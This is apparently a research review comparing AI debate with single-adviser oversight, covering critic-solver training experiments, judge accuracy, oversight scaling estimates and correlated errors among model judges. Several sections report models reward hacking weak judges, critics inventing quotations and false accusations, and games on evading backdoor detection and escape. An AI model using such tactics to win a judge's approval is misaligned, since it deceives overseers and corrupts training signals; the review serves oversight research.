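### Guarantees with a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar result using a single prover instead of debate. They object that debate requires two models of equal ability, suitable incentives and at least one truthful debater. Their protocols cover computations that consult human judgment, provided the result would stay the same if a small share ε of the judgments changed.

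Suppose reviewing a long contract takes a million small judgments, and the verdict would stay the same if up to 1% of them were changed. The prover predicts all the answers and sends a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that stops the prover from altering the list later. It also sends a short proof that the verdict follows from the list. The verifier then picks 300 entries at random and asks a person about them. If more than 1% of the entries are false, the chance that all 300 pass is below 5%, and a smaller share of false entries would not change the verdict.

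This version is secure only if the prover cannot break the cryptography. Another version needs no cryptography, but the verifier has to do more work. In both, the whole computation must be specified in advance and the prover must carry it out in full, whereas the proponent in Li and colleagues' protocol can divide up its claim as the debate proceeds.

A single prover can't provide such guarantees for every computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules them out when the computation consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier may have to check nearly all of them. But one random query is enough if the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, because two different polynomials of this kind rarely agree. A suitably encoded database can have this form. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could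 exploit the internal structure of human judgment in this way, since that would be like reading the code behind it.

These protocols treat people's answers as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead allow for mistakes by the human reviewer who questions a single model. In their protocol, each passed check adds evidence for the claim, and one failed check is enough to reject it. Suppose a faulty conference schedule always breaks at least 10% of its requirements. With 29 random checks, a reviewer who never misses a problem has less than a 5% chance of accepting a faulty schedule. But if the reviewer also sees a problem in 1% of the requirements that are met, they will reject about a quarter of the sound schedules.

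If a faulty schedule might break only one of 1,000 requirements, a reviewer who picks requirements at random needs about 3,000 checks to reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%, which is more than checking all 1,000 in order. If an opponent reads the schedule and points to the conflict, the reviewer needs only one check.

### What the second debater still contributes

The second debater is most useful for fragile arguments, in which a single error can reverse the conclusion.

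| Argument | One prover, with human judgment as a black box | Prover and opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Random checks are enough | Random checks are enough |
| Fragile, short enough to write out | A person may have to check nearly every step | A person checks the step that the opponent disputes |
| Fragile, too long to write out, but the opponent can find the flaw | No general guarantee | The debate follows one line to a claim that a person can check |
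| Fragile, too long to write out, and nobody can find the flaw | No general guarantee | No general guarantee |

In the two middle rows, the opponent searches for the flaw so that the judge doesn't have to. The same weights can fill both roles, but the opponent needs an opposed reward, because being rewarded only for having its argument accepted gives a model no incentive to report the flaws it finds.

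It may help if the debaters share weights. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving explains that the theory assumes the opponent has all the proponent's knowledge, for example because both are the same model or similar ones. A much stronger or very different proponent could raise points the opponent cannot answer.

The last row remains a gap in plans to use debate for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how debate might support the claim that a very capable system is safe, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among what is still needed. The safety case also requires good human input. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, a proponent can steer the debate towards such claims, and an opponent that correctly points out the error will still lose.

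## Experiments that set debate against a single adviser

Debate theory assumes that the judge follows the rules, but real judges, human or AI, sometimes reward length or confidence instead of truth. Only experiments can show whether two debaters help such judges more than one adviser does.

### Consultancy as the control

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a weaker judge, who can often question the model, decides whether to accept the answer. Debate adds an opposing model, so comparing the two methods shows what the opponent contributes. A judge working alone would be a poorer control, because debate could do better just by giving the judge a stronger model's explanation. Consultancy also resembles how models are ordinarily trained and used. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes it as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Human–LLM Deliberation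 as Interactive Proof* points out that a user reviewing one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

Experimenters usually tell the consultant which answer to defend and make it the wrong one half the time. If the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then

judge's accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, a judge who always agrees scores 50%. A judge who agrees 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 60% of the time when the consultant is wrong scores 65%. A more persuasive consultant might raise those rates to 95% and 80%, which would lower the judge's accuracy to 57.5%. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found this pattern in 2024, when judges agreed more with stronger consultants and were right less often.

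Assigning the adviser wrong answers tests how well a judge resists being misled, but it also makes consultancy look worse than it would be with a model that usually argues for what it considers true. In open consultancy, the model picks its own answer. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 75% of the time, and debate has to beat that figure. Another variant, double consultancy, appears in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) and gives the judge two advisers who answer independently. The judge then gets about as much advice as in a debate, but neither adviser criticises the other.

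Results up to 2024 depended largely on whether the debaters could see something the judge could not. In 2023, Michael and colleagues asked judges about short stories that only the debaters had read and could quote from. Debate between people helped judges more than a single human consultant did, partly because consultants obscured the relevant evidence, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not help. Khan and colleagues then got positive results with language models, also using text hidden from the judge. A 2024 study also led by Kenton found smaller gains when judges could see all the material, and debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first increase in judges' accuracy from training the debaters, again with hidden text.

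### Training a solver against a critic

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with a single adviser during training. In the baseline, which works like open consultancy, a solver trains on a weaker judge's verdicts. The debate version adds a critic. The solver and critic shared the weights of a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

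Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy that the baseline lost by learning from the judge rather than the answer key. The two-point difference between debate and the baseline comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs, and only one run used the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

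They consider it more important that the judge stayed reliable for longer. They measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.53. If the solver then learns to get 24 of the wrong ones accepted, the coefficient falls to 0.14, although the judge is still right about 69 of the 100 solutions.

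In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge kept working through solutions step by step, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Staying near the peak matters because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot stop training there.

### Opposed rewards, not a second set of weights

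The solver and critic shared the same weights, and outside critics with fixed weights had not helped, so the improvement did not come from a second model's knowledge or skill. Debates that allowed draws also did no better than the baseline. The improvement seems to have depended on the critic continuing to learn how to win at the solver's expense.

The critic's instructions mattered much less than its reward. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solver. Training produced the same adversarial behaviour with both. In a summary of the work by Kenton and colleagues, the team suggests that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. A judge assisted by a fixed critic is still such a source, but a critic in training can adapt to the solver's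 latest tricks.

The evidence does not completely isolate the effect of opposed rewards. The runs with fixed critics were preliminary, and no run trained both players together while rewarding the critic for accuracy. The main comparison also used unequal amounts of computation. Half of each debate batch trained the critic, and debate's learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's, so debate took longer to reach its peak. Longer training would not have helped the baseline, whose accuracy was already falling, but another single-model method might have used the extra computation better.

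Kenton and colleagues tried two such methods. In one, the judge chose the better of two attempts by the solver. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than in a baseline with the same number of judgments. In the other, the solver had to present its work in short numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy and did not stop the solver from exploiting the judge.

### A weaker judge and a hostile critic

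Kenton and colleagues tested whether a weaker judge would benefit more from debate by turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver quickly exploited this judge. One critique slowed this, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as the standard judge did with the critique alone. Adding the reply gave no advantage with the standard judge, which was already reliable without it.

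The arguments were often poor. The weakened judge's critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied with accusations in bold type and capitals. Even the standard judge's critic mixed real objections with quibbles about wording. Without a length limit, the critic won with long arguments, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

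Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because its purpose is to improve the solver's first answer during training, and users would see only that answer. The critic's lies still do harm if they lead the judge to reject good solutions or miss bad ones.

Two further experiments suggest that the critic's knowledge was not the main limit. With the solver fixed, Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions correctly and another to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The first learned its task, but the second improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

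The same study included a mild test in which the solver was instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instructions, and accuracy peaked at a similar level as before, with debate again doing better than the baseline. When the weakened judge's critic was also instructed to mislead, the judge became less reliable, but the solver ended up about as accurate. An instruction is probably much easier to train away than a goal acquired in earlier training, so the test provides little evidence about a solver that is misaligned from the start.

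### When a critic has few real errors to find

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking worsened during training.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to saturation. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems, and the judging was easy at the start. They limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to make the task harder. If 95% of solutions are right, an honest critic can win at most 5% of debates, so a critic rewarded only for rejections has to look for false objections that persuade the judge. In the Google DeepMind experiment, about a third of the early solutions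 had wrong answers, so the critic had more real errors to report.

A solver can improve even if the judge rejects most good work, because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a hostile critic gets the judge to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Right solutions still receive four times as much reward as wrong ones on average, so training still favors them until the critic removes that difference. Experiments on other versions of debate have also begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play the prover-estimator game.

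### Whether the critic has to be trained

Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic could be enough. They imitated training by selecting among a model's existing outputs. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged each exchange. Picking the solution with the best score imitates training the solver to win, and picking the critique that most lowers the score imitates training the critic.

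Selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems, a sign of reward hacking, but raised it by about 20 points on visual puzzles. Adding an ordinary critique reduced the damage from hacking on programming problems and formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critique barely changed accuracy. Adding a reply from the solver helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

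The group also let the lone solver reason for up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on proofs. This comes closer than most debate experiments to a fair test of whether one model could do the same work, though it does not count the many critiques used to score each solution.

In a follow-up analysis of why more critiques might help, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with replies. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from having the judge assess a solution several times independently, which requires neither training with opposed goals nor a second set of weights.

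In one of the group's examples, the judge reached the right verdict on a program because of a counterexample with wrong arithmetic, which shows how weak the checking can be. The program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. In a simple test case, the walk starts at the middle of three points in a row and continues until it has visited both ends. The formula gives 6 steps, but the right value is 5: one step to reach an end, then four on average to reach the other. One critique also gave 6, found no fault, and left the solution with a 59% chance of acceptance. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

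These results seem to conflict with the Google DeepMind runs, in which fixed critics failed, but selecting the best of 20 solutions is a weak form of training that treats each question separately. In real training, a model can learn a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. A fixed critic might therefore be enough under light pressure but fail under longer training, which the Arcadia experiment was not designed to test.

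### Judges that check and judges that repeat

Other experiments left the debaters untrained and measured only how well judges labelled answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy in five pairs of models. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A critic running on the same model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The judge could see the whole problem, so debate could not help by revealing hidden text.

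Judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are accurate with the share of solutions of that kind that it finds. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 70% accuracy, but its F1 scores are 82 and 0, which average 41. Macro-F1 therefore suits consultancy, where judges tend to accept too much.

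| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts the judge had checked itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
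| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. In every pair, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this generator-verifier gap was not enough for debate to help. Debate helped only where the critic classified solutions better than the judge did unaided and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated what the critic had written. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

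In the three successful pairs, debate mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions, reducing the share of wrong solutions they accepted by 7 to 10 points. This helps in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds made no measurable difference. That result comes from judging untrained debaters, so it does not contradict Kenton and colleagues' finding that a reply helped when they trained a solver against a weakened judge.

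Double consultancy, which adds a second independent adviser but no criticism between the two, gives some evidence that debate's gain did not come from extra computation. The second adviser raised the larger Qwen pair's score from 69.5 to 71.7, which could be chance, and lowered the smaller pair's from 69.4 to 63.8.

Debate had a much smaller advantage, however, when the judge was more capable. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge of the same size as the debaters, the score for consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score for debate rose only from 83.3 to 83.7. This cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also reduced the advantage, to 7.3 points. Some of the opponent's help is therefore unnecessary when the judge is more capable or better instructed.

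### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human and model judges on the same debates. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft policy and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers recruited human judges so that roughly half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

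The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The model judges here received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
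| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's accuracy rose, but it had started ten points below the consultancy group's and so had more room to improve. It ended only nine points higher, a difference that could be chance because the groups were small (about 92 and 80 people, judging from the percentages). The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence than the comparison between groups. People who were very confident after a debate were also right more often, so an overseer could accept only confident verdicts, though this would leave most cases undecided.

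Differences in knowledge can explain much of the contrast between people and models. The human judges knew little about the topics, so a debate could supply facts they lacked, much as the early debates did with hidden stories. Most of the models already answered more than 84% of the questions correctly, so debate could add little, and a persuasive argument for a false statement could lead them to abandon a correct answer. Gemma-3-4B had room to improve, but its accuracy fell to about chance, so high starting accuracy cannot explain every result. That model may have been too weak to tell the better argument from the worse one.

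Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold true or false general beliefs, so that the models would have more to learn. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4. The accuracy of Sonnet 4 copies with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that follows an instruction to believe something is not necessarily like a person who is honestly mistaken, so these failures may partly reflect obedience.

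Model judges did better in an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). All five types of judge in that study did better with debate than with consultancy. After debates, people judged 70.1% of claims correctly, while models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly when the debaters knew those personas. The two studies used different claims and judges, so they do not show whether models in general judge debates better or worse than people.

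### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens when the overseen model is much stronger than the overseer. They used Elo ratings, which express differences in skill as probabilities of winning. In their version, an overseer with rating G succeeds against a model with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

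A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its rating on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. In the debate game, models argued for assigned sides on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a judge tried to identify the correct side.

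More capable judges did better, but the debaters' ability made almost no difference. Engels and colleagues suggest this is expected when debaters oppose each other, since a stronger model can argue more convincingly for either side. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

They then estimated how likely oversight is to succeed when the overseen model is 400 points above the first trusted overseer in general ability. The calculation allows for a chain in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

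| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape attempt | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The judge's 51.7% is only about 3% of the way from guessing to perfect judgment. A chain of steps does not easily solve this, because every step has to succeed. With two steps, each would have to succeed at least 72% of the time for the chain to do better than 51.7%. For most of the games, the estimated rates fall further as the gap widens, and for debate they approach 50%.

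These figures extrapolate from simple games between models of early 2025, which got their opposing goals from instructions rather than training. The figures also measure whether oversight succeeds, not how much an opponent adds to a single adviser, and one can rise while the other falls. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, weakening the judge lowered the score for consultancy much more than the score for debate, so the opponent added more when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters. With a judge as weak as Qwen3-4B, debate lost its advantage over consultancy.

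In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also describe a capability threshold below which debate does not help a judge. A judge's ability to solve the problems itself is a poor guide to whether it meets that threshold. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its puzzles but gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. Gemini 3 Flash could test a critic's objection against the example grids in the puzzle, and it usually did.

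## Different knowledge and shared mistakes

In most of these experiments, copies of one model argued both sides. A model with different training might contribute more than another copy, because it may have knowledge the first model lacks and make different mistakes. Researchers have calculated how much the extra knowledge could help and measured how much the mistakes differ.

### What private knowledge is worth

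*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) derives a formula for what two models gain by pooling their knowledge. Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers, each of which defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that each model can represent only the answers in part of this space, and that an answer scores higher the further its arrow extends in one ideal direction.

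Let K be the best score that the better model can reach alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let η be the length of the part of the ideal direction that only the other model can represent. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the best pooled score is √(K² + η²), and

advantage of two models = √(K² + η²) − K

Suppose K is 0.8. If η is 0.1, the pooled score is √0.65, or about 0.806, so the second model adds only 0.006. If η is 0.6, the pooled score is 1 and the second model adds 0.2. Six times as much private knowledge gives about 32 times the advantage, because the advantage is close to η²/(2K) when η is small. A second model that knows only slightly different things is therefore hardly worth adding.

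If both models can represent exactly the same answers, η and the advantage are both zero. Young presents this as the case of models trained on the same texts, but also notes that chance differences between training runs can give models slightly different knowledge. Training on the same texts may therefore not be enough to make the advantage zero.

Each additional model adds less. If one model scores 0.6 and each added model contributes an η of 0.4 that the group doesn't already have, the pooled score rises to 0.72, 0.82, 0.92 and 1, so the gain shrinks from 0.12 to 0.08. Young expects the largest gains from models that specialise in different fields, such as medicine and law. Versions of one model with slightly different fine-tuning should have little new information to exchange, so a short debate should be enough.

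### When rivalry prevents pooling

Rewarding two models for beating each other in a debate can bring out a fact that only one of them has, because leaving it out may make that model lose. But competition can also stop them from building an answer that needs contributions from both.

Young shows this with a two-model game in which each model either contributes its best knowledge or argues for its own position. The joint answer scores R if both contribute, P if both argue, and S if they do different things, where R > P > S. Each model's payoff is the score of the joint answer, plus a bonus λ if it argues. The second model chooses after seeing the first model's move.

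Suppose R is 1, P is 0.8 and S is 0.5. With a bonus of 0.1, the first model gets 1 if both contribute and 0.9 if both argue, so it contributes and the second model does too. With a bonus of 0.3, the second model would still contribute if the first did, because 1 is more than 0.5 + 0.3. But the first model now gets 1.1 if both argue, so it argues and the joint answer scores only 0.8. The models stop pooling once the bonus λ exceeds R − P, which is 0.2 here.

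Even with the larger bonus, both models still benefit from a better joint answer. The usual form of debate removes this shared incentive because the models' rewards are fully opposed, so it may be a poor way to combine knowledge that is split between two models.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an upper limit on the advantage, because Young assumes that debate pools everything the two models know. But trained debaters may withhold knowledge or never learn to debate well.

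Young also assumes that an answer's score is the sum of its parts. But a treatment plan may be useful only if it suits both a patient's heart condition and their kidney disease. If each of two models understands only one of these conditions, neither can produce a useful plan alone, and using both can gain more than the formula suggests. Young gives a similar example, in which the score is the smaller of two quantities and each model can supply only one of them.

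The most important assumption for safety is that the judge applies the score perfectly. A perfect judge can't be deceived, so the formula gives no value to an opponent that exposes deception. Young concludes that using the same weights for both debaters, as Irving and colleagues suggested, removes debate's advantage. That is true of the advantage from pooling knowledge, but a fallible judge can still benefit from a debate between copies of the same model, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

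### Voters who share mistakes

A model that adds no new knowledge can still correct another model's mistakes if the two err on different questions. Suppose three models each err 20% of the time, independently. A majority vote is wrong when exactly two err, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, or when all three err, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The total is 10.4%, about half the error rate of one model.

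Anchan and Sen model shared mistakes by supposing that with probability ρ all the voters copy a single draw, and otherwise each errs independently. If ε is each voter's error rate, then

majority error = ρε + (1 − ρ) × (majority error of independent voters)

If the three voters share a draw half the time, the majority is wrong 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2% of the time. Adding voters reduces only the second term, so the error never falls below ρε, which is 10% here.

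| Voters | Majority error if independent | Majority error if they share a draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

A single model could use the same computation to think for longer. If that brought its error below 10%, it would do better than any number of these voters.

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between two voters' errors, but Anchan and Sen point out that correlation alone does not determine the floor. For example, if each voter is wrong 55% of the time on 30% of questions and 5% of the time on the rest, each still errs on 20% of all questions. Three voters together err on about 18%, but a very large panel gets nearly all of the harder questions wrong and errs on about 30%, which is worse than a single voter.

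Whether shared mistakes do harm also depends on what the group must decide. Suppose two checkers review proofs, and the pair accepts a proof only if both checkers do. If each checker misses 20% of flawed proofs, the pair accepts 4% of them when the checkers err independently and 20% when they make the same mistakes. If each checker also wrongly rejects 20% of sound proofs, the pair discards 36% of them when the checkers err independently but only 20% when they make the same mistakes.

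### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had developed them. Some of this agreement may come from unusually tempting wrong options, or from errors in the answer key that mark correct answers as wrong.

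Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and they err independently, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures only the agreement beyond what chance would produce, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It compares 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

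To express the effect of correlation on a panel of judges, researchers often calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are. The table shows three studies of panels.

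| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of models and prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and the most common label counted as correct. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A simulation in which the models made errors independently predicted about 94% for the panel. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were right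 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors were independent. However, people disagreed strongly on a third of the questions, so some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable readings that fewer people chose.

Panels with few effective judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges checked data about products sold online, and together they outperformed every individual judge. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt.

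Using models from different developers may not help in the same way when the models are the most capable ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six leading models, correlation averaged 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among Google's three Gemini models.

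The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were wrong more often. The mixed panel chose correctly 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a set of questions about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% against 68.0%.

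### Copies that fail together

Independent copies of one model might share even more mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested this with the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players give one another hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for what a hint means. The models read a transcript of the first two rounds and worked out which convention each player was using.

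When three copies of a Claude model observed the same player, all three were wrong between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 3.5 times as often. The next table covers players who had received a hint, so the models had some evidence about them.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if independent |
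|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

The better model made a third as many mistakes, but its copies shared most of them. In 78% of the cases where one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three copies in the sample did too. At maximum reasoning effort, the model used 13 times as many tokens and was no more accurate.

Most of the overlap came from players who were hard for every model to read. Even so, copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as predicted by a statistical model that allowed for this difficulty. Teams drawn from four different Claude models did not show this excess. Their members were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5, but all three observers misread a player only 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5. Using different models therefore helped a little, but could not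 make up for ambiguous evidence.

People share mistakes too. In two of the three human datasets that Beaumaster and Schrater examined, three people were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and in the third 39 times as often. In one of the datasets, from a forecasting tournament, forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training, but teammates who could see one another's forecasts were wrong together 15% more often than people from different teams. The organisers may not have assigned teams at random, but the result suggests that judges should reach their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

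### Judges that favour answers like their own

When one model judges another, shared mistakes can look like favouritism. Without an answer key, the judge relies on what it has learned, so it accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 71% of the time and that Llama-3.1-70B was right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was actually right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Excluding a judge's own answers from an evaluation therefore doesn't remove this bias.

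Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. A fair test therefore has to check whether the judge is just as likely to choose a wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

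Some evidence remains after controls of this kind. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check only wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient the checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were.

A judge may also favour work it believes is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, in a task with no correct answers. Self-preference disappeared when judges were not told whose selection they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whoever had made it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large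 Language Models* (2026), judges that scored answers against written criteria favoured their own work more when they recognised it. Hiding authorship can prevent the bias caused by labels, but a judge may still accept a mistake that it would make too.

### Checking by the same family or another

If shared beliefs make a model lenient when checking its own work, a model from another family should be a better checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models on nine benchmarks covering logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. They measured how much a solver's accuracy rose when a checker filtered its answers. Accuracy rose most with checkers from other families, less with checkers from the same family, and least when models checked themselves. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other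 models in their family.

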